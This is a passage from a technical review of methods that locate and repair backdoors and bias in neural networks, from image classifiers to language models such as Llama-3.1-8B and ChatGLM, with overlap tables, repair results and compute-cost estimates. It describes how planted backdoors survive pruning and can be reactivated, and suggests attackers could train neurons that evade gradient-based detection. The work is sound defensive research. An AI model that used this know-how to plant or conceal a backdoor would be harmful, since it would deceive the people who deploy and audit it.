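where r_i is neuron i's share of the planted neurons' total contribution to the output on triggered images. The shares add up to 1. Suppose there are ten planted neurons and a method names ten, of which five are right, and these five account for 70% of the contribution. The two sets together contain 15 neurons, so the overlap is 10 × 0.7/15, or 47%. Without the weights it would be 5/15, or 33%.

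The index is strict because each false alarm makes the denominator larger. If all planted neurons have equal weight and the method selects as many neurons as were planted, an overlap of 42% means that about 59% of the selected neurons were correct.

### What the six methods found

Xiao and colleagues tested Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Channel Lipschitz Pruning, along with two more general approaches. One, deepmufl, makes many slightly altered copies of a network, tests each one, and scores neurons by how the alterations affect the results. The other, SLICER, which they wrote for this comparison, treats the neurons that contribute least to predictions on clean images as the most suspicious.

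The table gives the overlap on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four architectures, and the average time per network. The last row gives the approximate overlap expected if the right number of neurons in each layer were chosen at random. For the 20% sets, about a fifth of random choices would be right, which gives an overlap of 0.2/1.8, or 11%.

| Method | 1–2 per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% | Mean overlap | Time |
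|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.31% | 10 s |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 5.97% | 716 s |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% | 36.05% | 389 s |
| Channel Lipschitz Pruning | 81.83% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.80% | 41.80% | 6 s |
| deepmufl | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% | 7.23% | 22,830 s |
| SLICER | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% | 12.48% | 2,474 s |
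| Random choice | under 2% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% | – | – |

The two methods that examine weights did far better on average than the others, but the size of the planted set affected them very differently. Channel Lipschitz Pruning found nearly all of the smallest planted sets, but its overlap fell from 81.83% to 18.80% as the sets grew. This is probably because a backdoor confined to one or two neurons per layer needs each of them to amplify the trigger strongly, whereas a backdoor spread over a fifth of the network doesn't. Adversarial Neuron Pruning stayed between 34% and 39% at every size.

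deepmufl and SLICER appear to improve as the planted set grows, and Xiao and colleagues describe them this way. Much of the improvement comes from the fact that guessing gets easier. deepmufl took more than six hours per network and did only slightly better than random choice on the three larger sizes.

Channel Lipschitz Pruning can do worse than guessing. Its overlap with the 20% sets was 7.2% on MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, and 4.4% on VGG-13 under a clean-label attack. Evidently, the most sensitive channels in these networks were often not the planted ones.

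Results also depended on the type of attack. Compared with *BadNets*, SRA lowered the overlap of Adversarial Neuron Pruning by about 22 points on average but raised SLICER's by about 30 points on the smallest sets. SLICER's increase makes sense because it looks for neurons that contribute little to clean predictions, and SRA disconnects the planted neurons from the rest of the network.

On average, the methods scored 2.21 times as high on VGG networks as on ResNets. ResNets have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that these make the planted neurons harder to find. However, Neural Cleanse raises this average considerably, because its mean overlap was 10.1% on VGG networks and 1.9% on ResNets. Skip connections barely affected Channel Lipschitz Pruning, which scored 43.5% on VGG networks and 40.1% on ResNets.

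The scores are a limited guide to real use because the researchers had each method flag as many neurons in a layer as were planted there, a number a defender wouldn't know. This helped Channel Lipschitz Pruning in particular. Its usual cut-off flags at most 10% of a layer, so it could never find every planted neuron when they made up 20% of the layer.

Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse searched only the penultimate layer, although the planted neurons were spread through the whole network. In VGG-16, this layer holds 512 of the 4,224 channels. If all planted neurons had the same weight, even a perfect choice within the layer would score only about 12% on the larger sets. Neural Cleanse's 11.8% on the 20% sets in VGG-16 is therefore close to this limit. Fine-Pruning's scores were low even allowing for the limit.

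### Pruning exactly the right neurons

Because the database records where the backdoor is, Xiao and colleagues could also test the effect of perfect localisation. The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell after pruning, again averaged over four architectures on CIFAR-10.

| Size of planted set | Planted neurons: attack / accuracy | Adversarial Neuron Pruning: attack / accuracy | Channel Lipschitz Pruning: attack / accuracy |
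|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 per layer | 95.3 / 0.0 | 80.3 / 9.4 | 94.9 / 0.4 |
| 5% | 83.9 / 13.4 | 92.9 / 4.8 | 79.4 / 16.6 |
| 10% | 90.9 / 24.2 | 89.1 / 15.0 | 59.4 / 45.7 |
| 20% | 94.8 / 45.8 | 78.2 / 35.1 | 27.2 / 54.0 |

Pruning the planted neurons removed most of the backdoor at every set size. Accuracy was unaffected for the smallest sets but fell by 46 points for the 20% sets. Fine-tuning only the planted neurons on clean images worked much better on the 20% sets, lowering the attack success rate by 90 points and slightly raising accuracy. So even when the backdoor neurons are located perfectly, deleting them is a poor repair if they make up a fifth of the network.

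For the 5% sets, Adversarial Neuron Pruning beat perfect localisation on both measures in all four architectures, even though its overlap with the planted neurons was only 39%. This is probably because its objective penalises any loss of clean accuracy. It searches for neurons the network can do without, whereas some of the planted neurons also help classify ordinary images.

A repair with Neural Cleanse can succeed even when most of the backdoor's neurons remain. For the smallest sets in VGG-13, its overlap with the planted neurons was only 21%, yet pruning the neurons it chose lowered the attack success rate by 85 points. Fine-tuning those same neurons lowered it by less than 2 points. Pruning had cut the backdoor's route to the output in the penultimate layer, but the planted neurons in earlier layers remained. Xiao and colleagues warn that these could become a threat again if someone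 reused part of the network in another model.

Fine-tuning can also hide poor localisation. On the 20% sets, fewer than a third of the neurons that Channel Lipschitz Pruning selected were correct, assuming equal weights. Pruning them removed little of the backdoor and ruined the network. But fine-tuning them lowered the attack success rate by 83 points, close to the 90 points from fine-tuning the planted neurons.

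A fall in the attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a method found the right neurons. The method may have broken the backdoor at some later point, or changed enough of the network for the remaining neurons to compensate. In the worst case, the network has stopped recognising anything, including the trigger. Checking clean accuracy rules out only this last possibility.

### A different order on ordinary backdoors

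Planted backdoors might favour some methods, so networks poisoned in the usual way provide a useful comparison. Iwahana and colleagues tested repairs against six attacks on ResNet-18, using 5% of the training data as clean images. The table gives the average attack success rate after each repair.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 19.6% | 65.4% | 33.4% |
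| Channel Lipschitz Pruning | 29.3% | 52.0% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 49.3% | 59.4% | 80.9% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 62.7% | 14.5% | 11.2% |

A different method came first on each dataset. Fine-Pruning had the lowest overlap in BDefects4NN but removed the most backdoor behavior on CIFAR-10. Here it included 50 epochs of fine-tuning on clean images, while the other three methods only pruned, which suggests that most of the removal came from the fine-tuning. Even so, Fine-Pruning left the *BadNets* backdoor working on every triggered image on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

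These networks have no planted set to compare with, so Iwahana and colleagues used the neurons in the last hidden layer with the largest trigger-activated changes as the reference. Of the existing methods, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning agreed with these relatively well on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but poorly on Tiny ImageNet. Yet it repaired networks badly on CIFAR-10 and well on Tiny ImageNet, so agreement in one layer is evidently a weak guide to whether pruning across the network will work.

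The paper's estimates of the trigger-activated changes were more accurate than those of the other methods, but pruning by them still left an average attack success rate of 46.0% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the network with the same estimates instead reduced the average to 2.4%. In a traffic-sign network with a *BadNets* backdoor, pruning reduced the success rate to 0.3%, but ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, which did not contain the trigger, then raised it to 98.8%. Enough of the backdoor must have remained elsewhere in the network for a little training to restore it.

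*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) cites two other studies in which backdoors that seemed to be gone were only dormant and could be reactivated. It also shows that overall accuracy can conceal serious damage. In one CIFAR-100 network, a repair cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in every repeat of the repair. With a hundred equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which small gains elsewhere can easily offset.

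### Repair methods on larger images

BDefects4NN's main experiments use small images. The SHARPEN comparison includes a VGG-16 that classifies 224×224 photographs, which have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. It measures repair instead of overlap because nobody had confined the backdoors to known neurons. Sun and colleagues' comparison includes two methods not yet described here, IR and APRNN. IR finds influential neurons and adjusts them by gradient descent. APRNN uses linear programming to compute a repair with a mathematical guarantee, without a separate step to locate neurons.

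The table averages results over three attacks: *BadNets*, a blended watermark and a slight warping of the image. The changes are relative, so a 50% reduction would take an attack success rate from 90% to 45%. Times are in seconds and include both locating the neurons and repairing the network.

| Method | VGG-13, CIFAR-10: attack / accuracy | Time | VGG-16, large images: attack / accuracy | Time |
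|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | −97.9% / −5.8% | 43 + 466 | −0.8% / −2.2% | 34,324 + 5,543 |
| AI-Lancet | −97.4% / −51.3% | 3,228 + 0 | −98.1% / −72.4% | 811 + 0 |
| IR | −97.9% / −16.6% | 4 + 8 | −91.0% / −43.7% | 1,196 + 305 |
| APRNN | −96.9% / −3.8% | 0 + 315 | −83.6% / −0.5% | 0 + 1,447 |
| INNER | −90.4% / −8.0% | 226 + 146 | −80.5% / −5.1% | 389 + 229 |
| SHARPEN | −98.7% / −1.0% | 8 + 24 | −91.9% / −5.3% | 12 + 169 |

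CARE's locating time rose about 800-fold, from 43 seconds to more than nine and a half hours, and the repair that followed removed almost nothing. CARE had done far better in its developers' own tests, so the failure may partly reflect the settings used here. SHARPEN needed about three minutes in total for the same network, but it also had a clean copy to compare with.

Sun and colleagues rank the methods by the reduction in attack success minus the loss in accuracy. On VGG-16, SHARPEN scores 86.6 and APRNN 83.1, although APRNN does not search for the responsible neurons. This makes it harder to credit localisation for the best results. APRNN's repair took about eight times as long as SHARPEN's whole procedure, so localisation may have saved time more than it improved the outcome.

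The results on a third network, a ResNet-18 for traffic signs, are harder to interpret. SHARPEN reduced attack success by almost 100% and raised accuracy by 4.7% on average. But the attacks had lowered this network's accuracy to between 86% and 88%, compared with 99% for the version without a backdoor, so the gain recovered part of that loss. One entry also looks like an error, because it shows INNER raising accuracy by 19.86% from 86.89%, which would put it above 100%.

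The controls with random and lowest-ranked neurons are better evidence that SHARPEN's choice of neurons mattered, at least for backdoors. For racial bias in the census network, adjusting random neurons had also helped, and adjusting even the lowest-ranked ones reduced unfairness by 16.7%. Adjusting the lowest-ranked neurons also reduced accuracy the most, by 3.1%, compared with 2.4% for the top-ranked ones. A repair that halved this bias would therefore be weaker evidence that it had found the right neurons than one that halved a backdoor's effect.

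On average over five combinations of dataset and protected attribute, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78% and IDNN, which freezes neurons instead of searching for new weights, reduced it by 68%. The other three methods, including CARE, reduced it by between 15% and 44%. IDNN reduced unfairness more than SHARPEN in one case, gender in the census data, by 72% compared with 57%. But it also lowered accuracy by 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for SHARPEN, so which repair is better depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up.

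Sun and colleagues report running times only for backdoors. For bias, *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with Arachne, a general repair tool that searches for new weights, on four image datasets and four tabular ones. The paper reports that its method improved fairness more than Arachne did and completed repairs faster. The method uses a fairness measure both to choose neurons and to adjust them, and the paper found that both uses were important.

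### Whether more computation helps

In the BDefects4NN results, slower methods tended to be slightly less accurate. The rank correlation between running time and mean overlap across the six methods is about −0.26, though six methods are too few to establish a trend. deepmufl took about 3,800 times as long as Channel Lipschitz Pruning and had roughly a sixth of its overlap.

A method's accuracy seems to depend more on what it computes than on how long it runs. Most of Neural Cleanse's running time goes to reconstructing a trigger, which doesn't help it find neurons in layers it never searches. deepmufl takes hours to test altered copies of the network, but its alterations weren't designed for backdoors. Extra computation may have been worthwhile mainly for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which took 65 times as long as Channel Lipschitz Pruning and had nearly twice the overlap on the largest planted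 sets.

These comparisons are between different methods, not between short and long runs of the same method. Longer runs make Shapley estimates more precise, but extra perturbation steps in Adversarial Neuron Pruning sometimes made the repair worse. Neither BDefects4NN nor the SHARPEN comparison included Shapley values estimated by sampling, as in Neuron Shapley and ShapPruning. It is therefore unknown whether these scores, which take much more computation, would find the planted neurons that Channel Lipschitz Pruning misses in the larger sets.

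## Why the cost grows with model size

Most of the networks timed so far have a few thousand neurons, while large language models have hundreds of thousands. Whether a method remains practical at that size depends mostly on how many times it has to run the model.

### Counting passes through the network

Let n be the number of neurons and D the number of test inputs. For the following methods, the number of passes through the network does not depend on n. Scores that use only the weights, as in Channel Lipschitz Pruning, need no passes. Average activations take D forward passes, because each pass produces the output of every neuron. First-order gradients take D forward and D backward passes for all neurons together, and integrated gradients repeat this at each step along the path. A population search tests every candidate repair on all D inputs in every generation.

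Single ablation runs the D inputs again for each neuron, and sampled Shapley values repeat that sweep for each sampled ordering of the neurons. The table gives the counts for 100 inputs. The times assume that a forward pass on Llama-3.1-8B takes 4 milliseconds and a backward pass takes 8.

| Method | Passes | VGG-16 (n = 4,224) | Llama-3.1-8B (n = 458,752) | Time on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
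| Weight-only score | none | 0 | 0 | – |
| Average activations | D | 100 | 100 | 0.4 seconds |
| First-order gradients | D forward and D backward | 100 of each | 100 of each | 1.2 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 20D forward and 20D backward | 2,000 of each | 2,000 of each | 24 seconds |
| Population search, 20 candidates, 100 generations | 2,000D | 200,000 | 200,000 | 13 minutes |
| Single ablation | nD | 422,400 | 46 million | 51 hours |
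| Sampled Shapley values, 50 orders | 50nD | 21 million | 2.3 billion | 106 days |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿD | over 10^1,273 | over 10^138,100 | – |

Each neuron is either in a set or out of it, so n neurons form 2ⁿ sets. Computing exact Shapley values requires measuring the behaviour V on every set, because its value on one can be unrelated to its values on the others. Each extra neuron therefore doubles the number of passes. At 4 milliseconds per pass, a single prompt would take 50 days for 30 neurons and 139 years for 40.

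Sun and colleagues note in the SHARPEN paper that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in general. If the neurons' effects added up, the calculation would be easy, because each Shapley value would equal the neuron's single-ablation score. It is hard only when neurons interact, and those interactions are also the main reason to use Shapley values.

### Ablating every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B

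Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. If an experimenter silences one neuron at a time, at all token positions at once, and measures the effect on 100 prompts of 100 tokens each, the experiment takes about 46 million forward passes.

A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. With 8 billion weights and 100 tokens, each pass takes 1.6 × 10¹² operations, and the whole experiment takes about 7 × 10¹⁹. An accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by processing many prompts at once would need about 50 hours. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention, which is small for short prompts. Reusing the results of the layers before the silenced neuron would save about half the work.

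Measured times are similar. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) timed exact measurements of single neurons in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 layers of 14,336 neurons each. In one layer, 2,416 measurements took 16.4 seconds on one task, and 5,664 took 21.8 seconds on another. Each measurement therefore took 3.9 to 6.8 milliseconds on average, although the prompts were probably shorter than 100 tokens. At these rates, measuring every neuron on 100 prompts would take 65 to 113 hours.

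Silencing each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B individually takes fifty hours on one accelerator, which is practical for a single experiment. However, this method misses backdoors in which either of two neurons is enough to produce the behavior, because silencing one leaves the other active. An exhaustive search for such backdoors would have to silence every pair of neurons. The model has about 105 billion pairs, so the search would take over 200,000 times as long, or about 1,300 years on the same accelerator.

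The compute needed for ablation also grows faster than the model itself. In a transformer with L layers of width d, the number of neurons is proportional to L·d and the number of weights to L·d². The compute for ablation is proportional to their product, L²·d³. Doubling both depth and width gives 8 times as many weights, but ablation then takes 32 times as much compute. Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many weights as GPT-2 Small and 12 times as many neurons, so ablating all of its neurons takes about 800 times as long. On the same assumptions, ablating all of GPT-2 Small's neurons would take less than four minutes. Gradient methods need only about 65 times as much compute for Llama-3.1-8B as for GPT-2 Small.

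Larger models also produce more false alarms. If noise gives one irrelevant neuron in 10,000 a suspiciously high score, the search will produce, on average, less than one false alarm in VGG-16 but about 46 in Llama-3.1-8B. Telling these apart from the neurons that cause the backdoor or bias takes more prompts or more sampled orders, and therefore more passes through the model.

### Memory, longer inputs and generated text

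Ablation needs little memory beyond the weights, which take up about 16 GB for Llama-3.1-8B at two bytes each. A backward pass also requires storing the intermediate values from the forward pass. The neurons' outputs take up 92 MB for a 100-token prompt and 9.2 GB for a 10,000-token one, and the other intermediate values add several times as much.

A neuron mask for the whole model takes under 2 MB, but learning it still requires backward passes. Methods that change every weight need much more memory. The forgetting step in Reconstructive Neuron Pruning would need a gradient for each weight, which would add another 16 GB. Lin and colleagues measure how far the weights moved, which also requires a copy of the original weights.

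Population searches have a different memory problem. Each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has two sets of 4,096 incoming weights, so adjusting just 20 neurons means adjusting 163,840 weights. For that many weights, the full covariance matrix that CMA-ES uses would have 13.4 billion distinct entries and take up 54 GB.

Longer prompts increase the computation in every pass. Using prompts of 1,000 tokens instead of 100 would extend the ablation experiment from 50 hours to about 500, and somewhat more once attention is included, because attention's computation grows with the square of the prompt length. The time grows more steeply if the experimenter wants to know at which token a neuron matters. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each neuron at each position as a separate node. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion nodes, and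 testing each one takes a forward pass.

An image classifier gives its answer in one pass, while a language model writes its answer one token at a time. Generating a 200-token reply to a 100-token prompt takes about three times as many operations as processing the prompt alone. The slowdown is usually more than threefold, because the model produces the tokens in sequence and the accelerator must reread all the weights from memory for each one. A person or another model must then judge whether the reply shows the unwanted behaviour.

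Researchers mostly avoid this cost by measuring the probability of a single next token, which takes one forward pass and gives a smooth quantity that works with gradients. This works well for a backdoor that forces a fixed word, or a bias in the choice between "he" and "she". It works less well for a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because many different replies would count as bad and the first token may not show whether the code is insecure.

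The search must be repeated for each behaviour under investigation. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's target may have to repeat it for every class, and one who checks for bias by race, age and gender needs different test pairs for each. Gradient methods can reuse a forward pass when the inputs stay the same, but each new measure of the behaviour still needs its own backward pass. Repetition adds little time to a method that takes seconds, but repeating a 50-hour ablation could take weeks.

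### Attribution patching and AtP\*

Researchers who study language models often use activation patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt instead of setting it to zero. For a backdoor, the two prompts could be the same text with and without the trigger, and for bias they could differ only in a name or pronoun. Patching takes as much compute as ablation, one forward pass per neuron and prompt pair.

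Attribution patching estimates the result for all neurons at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂V/∂a,

where a is the neuron's activation on the original prompt and a′ is its activation on the contrasting one. With a′ = 0, this is the activation-times-gradient score with its sign reversed. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many neurons the model has. For Chinchilla, this means three passes instead of 2.7 billion.

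Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to decide which nodes to test first. An experimenter ranks the nodes by estimated effect, then patches them one at a time, starting with the highest. This exposes false positives, since patching a node with an inflated estimate shows that it has little effect, but it misses false negatives because their low estimates rank them too far down the list to be tested.

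They found two main causes of false negatives. One is saturation, where the gradient is close to zero at the current activation even though a large change in the activation would affect the output. This mostly affected attention, whose weights are often near 0 or 1. A successful backdoor could cause the same problem at the output. If the attacker's chosen token has a probability of 0.999, the gradient of that probability is about a thousandth of the gradient of the token's raw score, so the raw score is a better choice for V.

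The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises V by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\*, an improved version of AtP, addresses each problem. For attention, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network, which adds less compute than two forward passes. For cancellation, it runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

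In a 32-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect would give an estimate of 1.00 for the example neuron. Blocking the neuron's own layer would give 0, and blocking each of the other 30 would give 0.01. The total is 1.30, and dividing by 31 gives 0.042. This is still too low, but it is four times the original estimate and might move the neuron far enough up the ranking for someone to test it.

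Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the true effects by patching and counted how many passes each method needed to find the most important nodes. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives, which included patching in random order and patching nodes in groups. In the 12-billion-parameter model, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, blocking layers greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons. Such neurons were rare, since finding 90% of the important nodes took far fewer passes than finding all of them.

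Averaging over many prompts also reduced cancellation, which tended to affect a neuron on some prompts but not others. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons when many prompts are available, and AtP\* for a single prompt pair. They also suggest patching random sets of the remaining nodes and using a statistical test to put an upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed. Their experiments covered ordinary behaviour, such as recalling facts. An attacker who knew that defenders relied on gradients could try to train a backdoor with saturated or cancelling neurons.

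### How large the errors are, and what it costs to correct them

The error depends a good deal on where the experimenter patches the neuron. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found a median error of about 35% in two Pythia models when they patched the neuron's input to the nonlinear function. The error was 4% to 6% when they patched its output, as ablation does, because the estimate then doesn't have to approximate the neuron's own nonlinearity.

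Errors can be larger for the components that matter most. For the five attention heads with the largest effects in Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on two tasks and 53% on a factual one. Zhang and Wang reduce such errors by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the slope changes:

estimated effect = δ · ∂V/∂a + ½ · δ² · ∂²V/∂a²,

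where δ = a′ − a. For neuron inputs in the smaller Pythia model, this reduced the median error from 35% to 12%. But on one task it raised the error for the top attention heads from 22% to 47%, because the changes in activation were too large for the approximation. Splitting each change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%. The correction can't help where V is completely flat around the current activation, since both derivatives are then zero.

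The extra accuracy isn't always worth the computation. Correcting neurons one at a time takes more computation than patching them, and patching gives the exact answer with one forward pass per neuron. Calculating the correction for all neurons together takes much less computation, but the result for neuron i is ½ · δ_i · Σ_j H_ij · δ_j, where H holds the second derivatives, so it includes interactions with every other neuron as well as the neuron's own curvature.

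Integrated gradients can run into the same problem. Using a single path for all the neurons takes little compute, but the scores then include the neurons' effects on each other. Using a separate path for each component isolates its effect but takes much more compute. Zhang and Wang put this at about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with 10 steps per head. The result only approximates the effects that patching would measure exactly in 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

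Zhang, Zheng and Wang use exact measurements to correct the estimates instead. They noticed that many neurons' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of neurons, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates of all neurons it hasn't measured. If the errors in a sample of five are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, the median is 0.02, and an estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.12. The method uses the rest of its budget to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

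With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, under 2% of the neurons, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same time was spent only on checking the largest estimates. This took 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer, or roughly a minute per prompt for the whole model. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so checking the largest estimates, which is simpler, may be enough for someone who only wants to know which neurons to repair.

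The number of neurons to check depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues checked the largest estimates until the total error fell below 1% of the total effect. This took 32 measurements per layer for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for working out which person a sentence refers to, and 5,664 for recalling facts. A defender investigating an unknown behaviour has no obvious way to tell in advance which of these tasks it resembles.

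### Searching by layer, block or random set

Another way to save passes is to test neurons in blocks, then test individual neurons only in the blocks that matter. With n neurons in blocks of b, the first step takes n/b passes per prompt, and testing every neuron in k of those blocks takes another k·b. If Llama-3.1-8B has 20 important neurons, each in a separate block, blocks of 150 reduce the total from 458,752 passes per prompt to about 6,000.

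Silencing neurons in blocks works if their effects roughly add up. But if one neuron raises V by 0.3 and another in the same block lowers it by 0.3, the block appears irrelevant. Redundancy is also a problem, because if two neurons in different blocks can each sustain a backdoor, silencing either block alone leaves the backdoor working.

SHARPEN first narrows its search by layer, but it scores each layer by an average, which can hide a single important neuron. If one neuron's contribution differs by 10 between the faulty and clean networks and the other 14,335 don't differ at all, the layer scores 0.0007 and ranks below a layer in which every neuron differs by 0.001. Ranking layers by their largest difference would avoid this but would be more sensitive to noise. Gradient estimates are also less reliable for whole layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, Zhang and Wang found a median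 error of 46% for the outputs of entire MLP layers.

Some searches choose one neuron per layer. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) score every neuron in the first layer of an image-classifying transformer and keep the highest-scoring one. They then add the neuron from the next layer that most increases the joint score, and repeat this through the last layer. One of their models, ViT-B-16, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, which allow about 7 × 10⁴¹ paths. The greedy search tries only 36,864 candidates, but it scores each one with a 20-step version of integrated gradients, so a single image requires about 740,000 forward and backward passes.

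Silencing the chosen path lowered ViT-B-16's accuracy by 2.4%, compared with 0.5% for an earlier path method. Silencing the most active neuron in each layer made almost no difference. The path therefore contains neurons that affect accuracy, but a better path may exist because the search never reconsiders an earlier choice. The search also has to select a neuron in every layer, including layers that don't contribute to the behaviour.

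Kramár and colleagues use random sets of nodes instead of fixed groups. They include each node in a set with probability p, patch the whole set, and repeat this many times. A node's score is the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. Every pass provides information about every node, so the number of passes doesn't have to grow in proportion to n. However, the effects of the other nodes add noise, and averaging it out takes more samples.

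Silencing random sets of neurons can also reveal some of the redundancy that single ablation misses. Suppose either of two neurons, A and B, is enough to keep a backdoor working, and the experimenter silences each neuron with probability p. Silencing A stops the backdoor only if B is silent too, so A's score is p. With p = ½ this equals its Shapley value, but silencing half the neurons of a language model would almost certainly stop it from writing sensible text. With a safer value such as 1%, A's score is only 0.01, which noise could easily hide.

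### NEAT: one vector in place of many examples

While the methods above reduce the number of neurons to test, *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) reduces the number of inputs. It combines all the examples of a concept, such as hate speech or a gender stereotype, into a single vector. To do this, it runs 2,000 example sentences through the model and averages the last layer's output, first over the tokens of each sentence and then over the sentences. It then feeds this average back into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token.

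NEAT then removes each neuron's contribution to its layer in turn and measures how much the probabilities of chosen words change. For a stereotype about men, these include "he", "father" and "king". The score is

E = Σ_t | log p_without(t) − log p_with(t) |,

where the sum runs over the chosen words t. For gender stereotypes, it subtracts the same sum for words associated with the other gender.

This reduces the number of tests from n × D to n, plus one pass per example to build the vector. Llama-3.1-8B with 100 prompts would require about 459,000 tests instead of 46 million. Each test also takes much less computation than a full forward pass, because NEAT sends the altered layer's output to the final normalisation step and the output layer, skipping the layers in between.

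Skipping those layers is probably the most serious source of error. A neuron in an early layer may detect a gendered name but affect the output only through later layers, so NEAT would give it a misleading score. Averaging also removes word order and context, so the vector can't represent a bias that appears only in particular kinds of sentence. The model also never received such an average as input during training.

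Kavuri and colleagues tested NEAT on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, by having the model predict people's gender from short biographies. Silencing the highest-ranked male neuron reduced accuracy for men from 98% to 69%, and silencing the top 11 reduced it to 5%, while accuracy for women rose slightly. NEAT can therefore find neurons with a strong and specific influence on gendered words, despite its shortcuts.

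The results for hate speech are less convincing. After the researchers silenced ten neurons, the average log-probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences fell to −12.2, which is lower than the −10.8 expected from guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model may therefore have lost more than its knowledge of hate speech, and only a test on ordinary sentences could rule this out.

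### Measuring only a shortlist

Shortcuts are most useful when they make a more careful method practical. If attribution patching narrows the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a shortlist of 1,000, ablating each one on 100 prompts takes about 7 minutes. Estimating their Shapley values from 50 sampled orders takes less than 6 hours, and testing all 499,500 pairs of them takes about 55 hours, roughly as long as ablating every neuron in the model once.

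Testing pairs among the 1,000 shortlisted neurons works only if the shortlist contains the right ones. Attribution patching only estimates the effect of changing one neuron at a time, so it could leave out both members of a redundant pair. Adding neurons that scored highly on a different kind of test, such as the change in activation when the trigger appears, would make this less likely but would take a few hundred more passes.

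## Locating backdoors in transformers and large language models

Localisation methods designed for image classifiers work poorly on language models, and some cannot be used on them without changes. Xiao and colleagues planted a backdoor in ChatGLM, an open language model with six billion parameters, which they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added the trigger word "cf" to 10% of the reviews, labelled these "negative", and trained only a random 10% of the units in each attention layer. The backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 95.29% and an attack success rate of 99.70%.

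They tested only one of the six methods in their study, Fine-Pruning, on this model, because the others did not directly fit transformers or text. They ran it on the last attention layer, where the units it chose had a 0.26% overlap with the planted units. Pruning the chosen units left the attack success rate at 99.63%. Fine-tuning them instead reduced both accuracy and attack success to zero. Guessing would get about half the reviews right, so the model had presumably stopped giving either label.

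As with the image classifiers, the overlap is low partly because Fine-Pruning searched only one layer. ChatGLM has planted units in all 28 layers, so under the same assumptions a perfect choice within the last layer would score only 3.6%. A random choice there would score about 0.35%, so Fine-Pruning did no better than chance.

### AtPatch: correcting attention instead of neurons

One possible reason for such failures is that the fault shows up in attention, which neuron methods don't examine. An attention head computes a table of weights, the attention map:

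A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

where Q and K hold a query vector and a key vector of length d for each token. The softmax function makes the weights in each row positive and makes them add up to 1. Row i therefore gives the proportions in which token i takes in information from all the tokens, and column k gives the weights that token k receives.

In *AtPatch*, Weng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that backdoors and unfairness in transformers both involve over-attention, in which a trigger or a protected attribute receives far too much weight. They tested this on 100 successful attacks against a small image transformer. Setting the trigger's columns to zero left 3 attacks working, while zeroing any other single column left 99.3 working on average.

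This experiment is weaker evidence of over-attention than it looks. Information moves between tokens only through attention, so zeroing the trigger's columns would stop almost any backdoor with a small trigger, even one that depended on particular MLP neurons. The attention weights are better evidence, because they averaged 0.71 in the trigger's columns.

AtPatch corrects the attention map while the model runs and leaves the model's weights unchanged:

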